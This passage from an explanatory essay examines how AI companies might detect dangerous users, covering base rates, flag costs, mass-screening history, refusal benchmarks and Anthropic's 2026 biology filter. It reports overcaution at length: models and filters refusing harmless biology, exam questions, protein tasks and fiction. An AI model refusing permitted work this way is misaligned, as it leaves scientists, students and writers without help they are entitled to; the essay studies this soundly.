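The percentages are not directly comparable. A friend's knowledge of a plan is better evidence than a clue that might signal one, and Silver and colleagues also counted expressions of feelings and fantasies as leakage. The people who were told also varied. In the school attacks they were nearly always friends, schoolmates or siblings, and most attackers never threatened their targets directly. Silver and colleagues found leakage in seven of the eight shooters under 18 but in only about half of the adults, so an adult who plans alone may tell nobody.

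Researchers can miss leakage when a friend keeps quiet or old records are thin. They can also overcount it, because investigators read years of messages after a massacre already knowing what the attacker did, and a remark that once sounded like a bad joke now looks like a warning. In 2016, for example, Park wrote on an antinatalist forum, "When people are lost and distraught, death is always an option". That sentence reads differently after a bombing, but at the time many unhappy people could have written it.

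All four studies start with attackers and estimate how many of them disclosed their intent, but a company that reads a disturbing message needs to know how many people who write such messages go on to attack. Suppose 100 people carry out attacks and 56 of them made threatening remarks beforehand. If another 560 people made similar remarks and did nothing, about one in 11 of those who made them was an attacker. If another 560,000 did, about one in 10,000 was. A study of the 100 attackers would report 56% in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to count the people who made such remarks and did not attack, who rarely appear in police files.

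The same problem affects research on admiration for killers. PERIL found that 131 of 210 plotters and attackers (62%) had praised or imitated an earlier attacker, most often the pair at Columbine. Fifty-two of them had posted tributes online. But many true crime fans discuss killers, and some draw them, without planning an attack. PERIL also treats inspiration by past attackers as one of the grounds for including a case in its database, which raises the 62% figure.

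Leakage can still save lives when someone close to the person acts on it. The authorities stopped about half of the plots in PERIL's database, and several of the American cases began with a report from a bystander or a school's threat assessment team. A company may have only the threat, whereas a classmate who hears one usually also knows something about the person's life and whether they own a gun.

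### An isolated case or an early sign

In *Efilist Bombing*, Shields considers Palm Springs more of an isolated case than the start of a campaign. She judges that efilists as a movement lack the intent to commit violence and have limited capability, though another lone believer could still act. The known numbers are consistent with her view, since the efilism forum that Reddit closed had thousands of members, but the public knows of only one efilist bomber and one alleged accomplice. In March 2025, Park posted that he was looking for antinatalists near Washington state to "start some protests or just any in-person events", but nobody replied publicly.

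Baumgartner sees the bombing as part of a disturbing pattern of misanthropic attacks from obscure online subcultures, and groups it with two school shootings. Bartkus had some connection to those subcultures, since his manifesto directed readers to the writings of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooter. PERIL has found admiration for the same killer in 17 plots and attacks. Park's involvement shows that two people with these beliefs could find each other online and, if prosecutors were right, prepare violence together.

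But the rise in nihilistic violence is weak evidence for this second reading. Most of it involves school attackers and abusers who have no interest in efilism, and the ISD analysts would not class Bartkus's attack as nihilistic violence. A second efilist attack, or later attackers who cited Bartkus, would be better evidence. He isn't among the six attacks or attackers that PERIL finds are cited most often, though he has had less time to become notorious than the Columbine pair.

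A period without attacks would not settle the question either. Suppose no efilist attacked anyone in the 18 months after Palm Springs. If such attacks happened independently and averaged one every ten years, the chance of a gap that long would be 86%. The chance would be 22% at one attack a year and about 1% at three a year. Such a gap would therefore be good evidence against a sustained campaign, but would not rule out another bombing every year or two.

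## What rarity does to any system of detection

Even if an efilist attacked someone every year, people like Bartkus would be extremely rare among the billion users of a large AI service. A detector could recognise most of them and still be wrong nearly every time it flagged somebody. A company therefore needs to know the detector's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. That depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, the share of all users who are dangerous.

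*Who Wrote This?* (2026), an explainer on software that detects AI-written text, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of those written by people. In a pile of 10,000 essays, 100 of them by AI, it flags 95 of the AI-written essays and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-written. If AI had written half the pile, 95% of the flagged essays would be AI-written.

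In general, let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of dangerous people whom the system flags) and f the false positive rate (the share of harmless people whom it flags). Then b × d of all users are dangerous and flagged, and (1 − b) × f are harmless and flagged. Dividing the dangerous flagged users by all flagged users gives:

PPV = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, false flags swamp the true ones unless f is about as tiny as b.

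### A billion users

Suppose a company has one billion users, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then uphold 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
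| Before screening | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Kept by the reviewers | About 86 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 118 |

Each stage helps a great deal, but more than 99% of the people on the final list are still harmless. That result depends on a base rate nobody knows. If there were 1,000 dangerous users, roughly Bostrom's guess of one in a million, about one in 13 of the people left after review would be dangerous. If there were only ten, about one in 1,200 would be.

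*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how high a detector's likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, must be for half of its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio has to be at least 99. In the billion-user example it has to be almost 10 million, but the classifier's ratio is 900, and the ratio for the classifier and reviewers together is 85,500. Even 900 is high for violence prediction. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, had a ratio of about 4.3 for violent reoffending in one Florida county. In the billion-user example, a classifier with that ratio would be right about once in 2.3 million flags.

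Pollanen's bound applies to any method, including human judgement, though a long conversation might reveal more than the criminal records COMPAS uses. A company can't avoid this limit by rescaling its risk scores, because rescaling leaves everyone ranked in the same order.

The example also assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the classifier. Both work from the same text, so both may flag a novelist's questions about a plague. If reviewers kept 20% of the false cases instead of 1%, about 200,000 harmless people would remain alongside the 86 dangerous ones, so only about one in 2,300 of those remaining would be dangerous. A reviewer who agreed with every flag would add expense without removing any false cases. Reviewers help most when they have information the classifier lacked, such as the account's history.

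A false positive rate measured on ordinary users can mislead for a similar reason. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of harmless cases chosen to be difficult. Pollanen gives a hypothetical example of two groups with the same rate of violence. The police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members collect more "risk factors". A flag is right 11% of the time in that group and 64% of the time in the other. Virologists and crime writers could likewise collect risk factors by doing their jobs, which would make them difficult cases for a detector.

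It also matters whether 0.1% is a rate per user or per message. If it were per message and the errors were independent, a harmless person who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster on the same people, which would lower that chance, but you still can't tell from a per-message error rate alone how many harmless customers a company will flag.

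### When a flag is worth acting on

A low positive predictive value doesn't settle whether a company should act. Let p be the positive predictive value, B the expected harm that acting on a true flag would prevent, and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting does more good than harm if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

B must be greater than C times the number of false flags per true flag. In the example, that number is about 11,111 before human review and 117 after it. B is the damage of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that the person would otherwise have succeeded and that the company's response would stop them. B is lower if the person could switch to another model.

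The costs in this table are again assumptions.

| Response | Cost to each harmless user | B needed before review | B needed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker answer | $1 | $11,000 | $117 |
| A closed account | $1,000 | $11 million | $117,000 |
| A police visit | $10,000 | $111 million | $1.2 million |

Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people, each death counts as a loss of $10 million, and acting on a true flag has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing the attack. Then B is $1 million. At that value, the company should give weaker answers to everyone the classifier flags, but close accounts only after review. Sending the police narrowly fails the test, even for reviewed cases.

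When the US Senate was considering data mining, the search of large databases for patterns that might reveal terrorists, it heard from Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on security technology. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), he accepted that a single screen for terrorists would flag mostly innocent people. But he argued that a flag should only be a reason to look further, never proof of guilt or an automatic trigger for serious consequences. OpenAI likewise reserves its in-depth investigations for a limited subset of cases.

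The company can afford to have people review the flags. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing all million would take 83 people a year. At $100,000 per reviewer, that comes to about $97,000 for every dangerous user still on the list after review, well below the B of $1 million in the example. Strangers would also read people's private conversations, and that harm is harder to put a dollar figure on. If a flag automatically closes an account instead of serving as a lead, the company has to use the higher cost in the table.

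The $1 row shows why a company might reasonably pass a million harmless requests to a weaker model, provided the cost stays near $1. That may be about right for a student who wants help with one exam question, but a virologist who can't use the stronger model for a year's work could lose far more.

Independent signals can raise p quickly, because their likelihood ratios multiply. In the billion-user example, a third independent check with a likelihood ratio of about 117 would make half of the remaining flags correct. Taipale relied on this kind of gain. He described systems that start with a screen that needs few resources, apply more demanding ones later, and recover missed terrorists by following their links to people already found. A lone attacker has few or no such links. Taipale assumed that attacks large enough to endanger a country generally still needed some organisation, but AI models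 might make that less true.

Combining signals helps much less when they share weaknesses, and a poor combination can do worse than a single detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combined system for spotting AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combined system's flags would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's, because the combined system's false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

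Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scores 832 accounts that misused its models for cyberattacks. Each score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of three components: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The paper adds the components because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. With multiplication, an inexperienced user who accidentally built a working attack tool would score zero overall for lack of intent, even though Anthropic would still want to know about the tool.

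That makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention, but it means someone can get a high score without intending harm. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, so the study can't show how many harmless customers would have scored just as high. Investigators can also examine the malicious code a hacker leaves, but they may have only typed questions to go on when someone wants everyone dead.

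### When the harm is almost infinite

The remaining argument for tolerating false alarms is that one missed case could do more harm than all of them combined, which makes B very large in the inequality. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms about mass murder than about shoplifting, but with human extinction, B could be large enough to justify almost any number of false alarms.

At $10 million for each death, killing 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If each dangerous user had a one in ten million chance of killing everyone, and the company's response were certain to prevent it, B would be $8 billion. Under the inequality, any response would be justified if its cost to each harmless person flagged by the classifier were less than $720,000. With ten million harmless users for each dangerous one, the company could even do without a classifier and justify spending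 up to $800 per user to watch everyone, well above the $140 a year that Bostrom estimated for his wearable cameras. Counting future generations would raise these limits enormously.

The one-in-ten-million chance is a guess, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish it from a chance a thousand times smaller. That smaller estimate would lower the limits to $720 for each flagged person and 80 cents for each user. Giving flagged requests a weaker answer passes the test with either estimate. Sending police to visit everyone the classifier flagged passes only with the larger one, so the case for the visits rests almost entirely on a guess.

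The response can also cause large harms. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) counts disproportionate reactions to terrorism as a threat alongside terrorism itself, and cites the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942. A calculation that includes a tiny chance of extinction should also include the tiny chance that a system for watching everyone ends up serving a dictatorship. The council also rejects "it's better than doing nothing" as a sufficient reason to deploy a programme.

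### Earlier attempts at mass screening

Jonas and Harper (2006) argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that data mining could not find the next terrorists, despite the hopes of American officials after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag about 3 million of the 300 million in the United States. They also thought that nobody could build a good test, because major attacks happened only once or twice every few years and each was different. By contrast, banks can train fraud detectors on thousands of known cases a year.

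Their most telling example is a search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the attacks, he searched for people in America with traits he thought might suggest terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers, though Jonas and Harper stress that he already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. People on his list were about 66,000 times as likely to be hijackers as people picked at random, but more than 99% of them were not hijackers.

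Taipale replied that a system could learn from the more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons. That approach would have suited Aum Shinrikyo, whose earlier crimes included land fraud and murder, better than it suits a lone person with an AI model, who may do nothing illegal until very late.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects instead. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers since early 2000, and following their shared addresses and phone numbers could have led to others. In the formula, starting from a suspect raises the base rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the effect for a reasonably accurate lie detector. When half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are guilty. When one in 1,000 employees of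 a security agency is a spy, only 0.4% of those who fail are spies. A tip from a friend or relative could raise the base rate for an AI company in the same way.

In its 2008 report, the council mostly agreed with Jonas and Harper. It concluded that automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable, and that nobody should face arrest, a search or a loss of rights because of a data-mining result alone. But it accepted that such results could help people decide where to investigate, which was much of what Taipale wanted. It also warned that judging someone's intent from what they read or search for invades privacy more than judging their capability does. A company looking for people who want everyone dead has to judge intent in this way.

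Banks have much more experience flagging customers. American financial institutions must file a suspicious activity report when, among other cases, they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal money. They filed more than 2.3 million reports in 2019, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a GAO audit for Congress. They filed 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

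Very few of the reports concern terrorism. FinCEN counts 636 that included subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme, equivalent to about one in 7,500 of the year's total. The rest aren't all false alarms, since the system mostly deals with fraud, drug money and other crimes far more common than terrorism.

Investigators seem to use bank reports more to learn about people they already suspect than to find new suspects. In 2025, 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the US tax authority opened had at least one bank report about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a report. Both figures include routine reports of large cash transactions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports have become less valuable four years in a row. An AI company could keep conversations for the police to search once they had a suspect, but it would have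 to store everyone else's private conversations too.

No one knows how many suspicious activity reports prove useful. GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. When the Justice Department asked agencies for the statistics Congress had required, none supplied them. This problem could be harder for AI companies. A bank can ask a customer whether a payment was fraudulent, but an AI company that closes the account of a suspected mass murderer may never find out whether it was right.

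## Published tests: telling dangerous requests from research and fiction

Companies seldom learn whether someone they blocked was dangerous, so researchers test models and filters on requests they have already labelled as ones to refuse or to answer. They count the harmless requests refused and the harmful requests answered. A model can avoid one kind of error entirely by refusing everything or answering everything, so some researchers combine the two in a score called Youden's J, which is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. The score is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that refuses at random.

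Researchers choose the labels in different ways. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a biology test published in July 2026, uses 542 requests written by 15 specialists with doctorates, and reviewers had to agree on each one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorts 141 protein-design requests using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 805 requests that one AI model wrote and another checked, after which four computer science students reviewed the results.

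### A label on a text is not a label on a person

These labels describe requests, not the people who might send them. Weidener and colleagues assign their most dangerous tier to a request to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, because the toxin is on a government list. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) labels a similar request about a snake toxin as routine because it resembles work on antivenoms. Judged by these labels, a filter that refused both requests would be right about the first and wrong about the second, although either could come from an honest scientist or a poisoner.

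Uppaal and colleagues come closer to measuring intent by writing the same task in three versions, with a harmless, an ambiguous or a malicious purpose. This tests whether a model reacts to a purpose the user reveals, but a careful attacker would hide theirs. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had the same difficulty with real ChatGPT requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, they assigned intent from the request alone and acknowledge that such labels can be subjective.

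A perfect score would therefore show that a model's classifications match the labels people gave the requests. To test whether it can identify dangerous people, researchers would need requests from people whose intentions are known.

### BioTIER's three tiers

Marshall and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio, sort biology into three tiers according to who should get an answer.

| Tier | Requests | Content | Who should get an answer |
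|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics with the highest risk | Only vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers sent each request ten times to 52 models from ten developers. If a developer's filter didn't block the request, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for.

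The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the requests in the top two tiers. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most in both groups, with 96.4% of the harmful requests and 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and 21.3%, while Anthropic's other models refused roughly 11% to 14% of the harmless requests.

A student asking about ordinary biology would probably be refused less than 23.7% of the time. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary, and the two strictest models mostly refused requests from those themes. The 96.4% is also inflated, because it counts every refusal in the middle tier as correct, even though Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to get those answers.

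The test also doesn't measure whether an answer was accurate or would help anyone do harm. It counts a useless answer to a dangerous question as a failure to refuse.

A single theme, which the researchers don't identify for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the harmful requests that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request in that theme. This looks more like a shared gap in what developers had thought to restrict than like random error.

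Scores also changed within weeks of the first run. The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026, using the same requests and grading.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, first run | Harmful requests refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

None of Gemini's refusals came from a separate filter in the first run, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had apparently added one. Gemini's refusal rate for harmless requests changed by no more than about two percentage points, which is good evidence that a developer can sometimes catch more harmful requests without blocking many more harmless ones.

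Gemini's J in July was between about 0.70 and 0.74, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.73. But Gemini answered about 27% of the harmful requests and Claude about 4%, while Claude refused far more of the harmless ones. J gives the two error rates equal weight, so it can't show which model is better for a company that fears a catastrophe.

### Why the same model gets different scores

Weidener and colleagues found much higher rates of refusal for harmless requests in RefusalBench. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, compared with about 2% or less for GPT-5.5 in BioTIER. BioTIER's harmless requests tend to be short and conceptual, whereas those in RefusalBench are professional tasks involving ordinary human proteins. Even within RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 10% of the harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of those to design an enzyme. A filter's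 false positive rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask it.

RefusalBench also shows a model becoming stricter without scoring better on dangerous requests. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests rose from 33% to 77%, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Both versions refused every request in the most dangerous tier, so the newer one had no room to improve there. It may be better at catching harder cases that the test didn't include.

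Wintermute and colleagues tested harder cases. They took 61 routine tasks from published research and had specialists write 46 fictional tasks with hazards that took expert analysis to find. Across 16 combinations of models and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which is worse than refusing at random.

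The test was difficult by design, since many routine tasks contained alarming words and the hazardous ones lacked obvious warning signs. The result is therefore strong evidence that filters react to wording, but it doesn't show how often they fail on everyday requests.

A model that examined the biology might do better than a filter that reacts to words, but the filter often blocks the request first. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused only another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%. The gain was small, and the filters left few cases from which to measure it.

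### Two tests of harmless requests

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (*BioFirewall*, August 2026) tested BioFirewall, a rule-based program that screens plans for editing human genomes. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but this is weak evidence that it avoids false positives, because 280 of the plans came from one template and differed only in the name of the gene.

If a program wrongly refuses a share r of legitimate plans, the chance that it refuses none of n independent plans is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for r:

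r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The program refused none of the 288 plans. If the plans were independent, the upper limit on its refusal rate would be about 1%, but they came from only three templates, and with n = 3 the limit is 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures and make no promise about how the program would perform in real use. The result doesn't count plans that the tested program sent to a human for review, and a program that approved everything would also have refused none.

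They also asked general AI models to screen protein sequences, using 100 harmless sequences and 100 safe stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 18 of the harmless sequences and 71 of the stand-ins. If a company treated every missing verdict as an alarm, the model would catch 82% of the stand-ins and wrongly flag 18% of the harmless sequences. On the same 200 sequences, a specialised classifier caught 63% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sequences.

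*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a smaller test, found that the filter Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, or 36%. The questions were the first 15 in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
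| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and an answer seems very unlikely to have helped a poisoner.

The write-up has no named author or date, and it reports one run of each question through a single coding tool. The first 15 questions in a subject may not be typical of the rest. The most striking finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, is the least certain, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. But the filter clearly blocked a lot of harmless biology in that run. Since every question came from an exam, the test doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the filter would miss. Anthropic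 can also change the filter without changing the model.

### What is known about fiction

No published test appears to measure how often current models refuse violent or apocalyptic stories. The closest large study, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), looked at 275,635 story requests that people had sent to older ChatGPT models. It classed 43.5% of the requests as explicit, meaning sexual, fetish or body-humour content, but had no matching label for violence, so its figures can't show how a model treats a story about a massacre.

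*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) offers partial evidence from retellings of real events. Researchers asked models to turn news articles into stories 2,000 times, and the models declined 74 times. Claude declined 72 times, GPT twice and Gemini never. Only 42 refusals seemed to be on policy grounds, and the stated reason for another 23 was that there was no event to narrate. Each article went to only one family of models, so Claude may have received more difficult articles. The researchers also didn't judge whether the refusals were justified.

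Filters for other dangers can also block fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative requests as "violative cyber content", even after several attempts. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. These are anecdotes, but a writer in the same position would have no obvious way to correct the mistake.

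No published test seems to isolate whether putting a request in a story changes what the answer would enable someone to do. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*. They split each of 600 requests into a background sentence, which could sound alarming or innocent, and a question, which could have a dangerous or harmless answer. Twelve openly available models refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. Models that refused fewer of these tended to answer more of the dangerous questions. A fictional setting is only one kind of background, so the result is indirect evidence about novelists.

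### Judging the purpose or the answer

A novelist writing about a doomsday cult might ask for a scene in which the leader tells his followers that humanity must die, while a young chemist in the group begins to doubt him. The request uses alarming words, but the answer would contain only dialogue, fear and a quarrel. If she then asks for the chemist to explain a method that would really work, her purpose is still honest, but anybody could copy the explanation from the novel and use it.

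A model that judged purpose would have to assess whether she was really a novelist, and it might answer both requests if her claim seemed true and refuse both if it didn't. A model that judged what someone could do with its answer could write the first scene for anyone and keep the chemist's explanation in the second vague. The novel would lose little, since few readers could tell whether the method worked. The leader's speech is a harder case, because a real recruiter could copy a persuasive sermon.

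OpenAI moved towards judging the answer when it trained GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues describe a training method that scores each answer for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two scores. With invented scores, the novelist's second request might work out like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene with a working method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
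| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The scene with the method left vague | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

An unsafe answer gets no reward, no matter how helpful it is, so the model learns to give the most helpful safe answer. OpenAI used about 9,000 real requests to compare this method with ordinary refusal training. Models trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use requests, were about as safe on openly malicious ones, and were more helpful. A user's stated purpose still matters. OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information to someone who says they want to blow up a building.

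A vague answer can still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues report that when 20 models answered ambiguous requests in general terms, an AI grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe. When the models turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, it judged 19% unsafe. For the novelist, this would mean writing about the chemist's shaking hands instead of summarising the method. The grader agreed with human raters least on these ambiguous requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

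Judging the answer rather than the person asking suits fiction because a story seldom needs instructions that work. But scientists often do need them, and an answer that helps an honest virologist may help a dangerous one just as much. In that case the model has to consider who is asking.

### Predicting violence from writing

A company might hope to answer that question from the user's own words. Researchers have tried to predict violence with machine learning for decades, but seldom from text. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies with more than 2 million participants, and only five analysed text. That text came from police reports or medical records, which professionals write about a person, not from the person's own messages.

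Most studies reported AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen violent person than to a randomly chosen non-violent one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the published models scored from 0.68 to 0.99. But the reviewers found a high risk of bias in 31 of the 38 studies, often because the researchers had too few violent cases for the number of traits they examined. A model trained on too few cases can memorise its training data and fail on new people. Only three studies tested a model on people from another place or time.

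In the review's two studies of extremism, 1,420 of the 2,328 participants (61%) had the outcome the models were meant to predict. The share among chatbot users would be tiny, so most flags would be false.

Studies that use attackers' own words have tiny samples. *Profiling School Shooters* (Neuman, Assaf and colleagues, 2015) compared texts by six school shooters with 6,056 texts by other men. The shooters' texts scored higher for narcissism, humiliation and revenge. A sample of six shooters can suggest what to look for, but it can't show how many humiliated and vengeful writers never hurt anyone.

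*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier tested on 839 quotations from terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians, taken from the website Wikiquote. It was right 81% of the time about extremism and 97% of the time about terrorism. The people quoted were already well known, often for what they had done, so the classifier was not forecasting anyone's behaviour.

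Another approach looks for identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group that some researchers link to extreme violence. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025) tested a scoring system on 1,971 passages from 15 manifestos. The researchers split the passages at random, so the system could be trained and tested on different parts of the same manifesto. It may have learned to recognise the 15 authors as well as signs of violence. *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026) proposes that social media companies use the system. Even if it works for people who would kill for their group, it could miss someone who hates every group equally.

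*Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* is more cautious. It scores whole online groups to help investigators decide which to examine first, and leaves scoring individuals to later research.

The choice of comparison group can also make prediction look easier than it is. *The Grievance Dictionary* describes earlier studies that compared the writings of lone attackers with those of bloggers and of non-violent activists such as Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela. It is much easier to tell a killer's manifesto from King's writing than from that of an angry efilist who will never hurt anyone. For a fair test, researchers would have to collect writing from many people who sound alike before any of them had acted, and follow them for years. Even a very large study of people who express omnicidal intent might end without any of them carrying out an attack.

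## Biology filters in use: what Anthropic reported in 2026

The biology filter on Claude Fable 5 sorts requests by topic. It isn't designed to pick out future mass killers from their writing, which nobody has shown how to do. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, the filter covered almost all of biology and passed most questions about biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

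Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it doubted that this was still enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic released the model with a crude filter instead, so that people in other fields could start using it.

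### What the broad filter was for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, treats two dangers separately. The first is that the model could help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon. Anthropic assumes that it could, as it assumed of earlier models, and kept the narrow filter to prevent this. The second is that the model could replace the few experts who know how to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of this, but the judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and improve their chances of success. The broad filter is a response to the second danger.

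The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used the model to write a plan for protecting a crop from disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant disease experts. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish that. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been otherwise.

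Anthropic therefore broadened its filter mainly to guard against governments and expert teams. A lone beginner who wanted everyone dead would more likely need help with known methods, which the narrow filter already covered. But Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the model.

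### The safety margin

Anthropic's biology filters also block some questions that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. A classifier sometimes rates a dangerous question as closer to harmless than it is, and without the margin the filters would let that question through. The margin was extremely wide at launch.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions the filters affected sometimes comically broad, which fits the results of the exam-question test described earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic had warned customers that the filters would catch harmless requests, but said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback for any reason, including cybersecurity. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists were affected, because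 if 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filter had interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still have been below 5%.

### The August revision

In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People who ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that these restrictions left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

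An 85% reduction in fallbacks can come from training the classifier to place questions more accurately, which does not reduce safety, or from moving the boundary towards the dangerous end, which lets through more dangerous questions that the classifier misjudges. Anthropic describes doing both. It says it verified that the new filter would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often the old or new filter missed dangerous requests.

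The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new filter still catches dangerous users, because they are so rare. Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 requests, ten of them from people who meant harm, and the new one diverts 14,990 of the harmless requests. Fallbacks fall by 85% if it also catches all ten dangerous requests, and by 85.01% if it misses them all.

If the new filter does catch as much as the old one, the revision is a big improvement, because the company would inconvenience far fewer people for each dangerous one it caught. In the earlier example of a billion users, an 85% cut in false flags would raise the share of flagged people who are dangerous from about one in 11,000 to about one in 1,700, though nearly everyone flagged would still be harmless.

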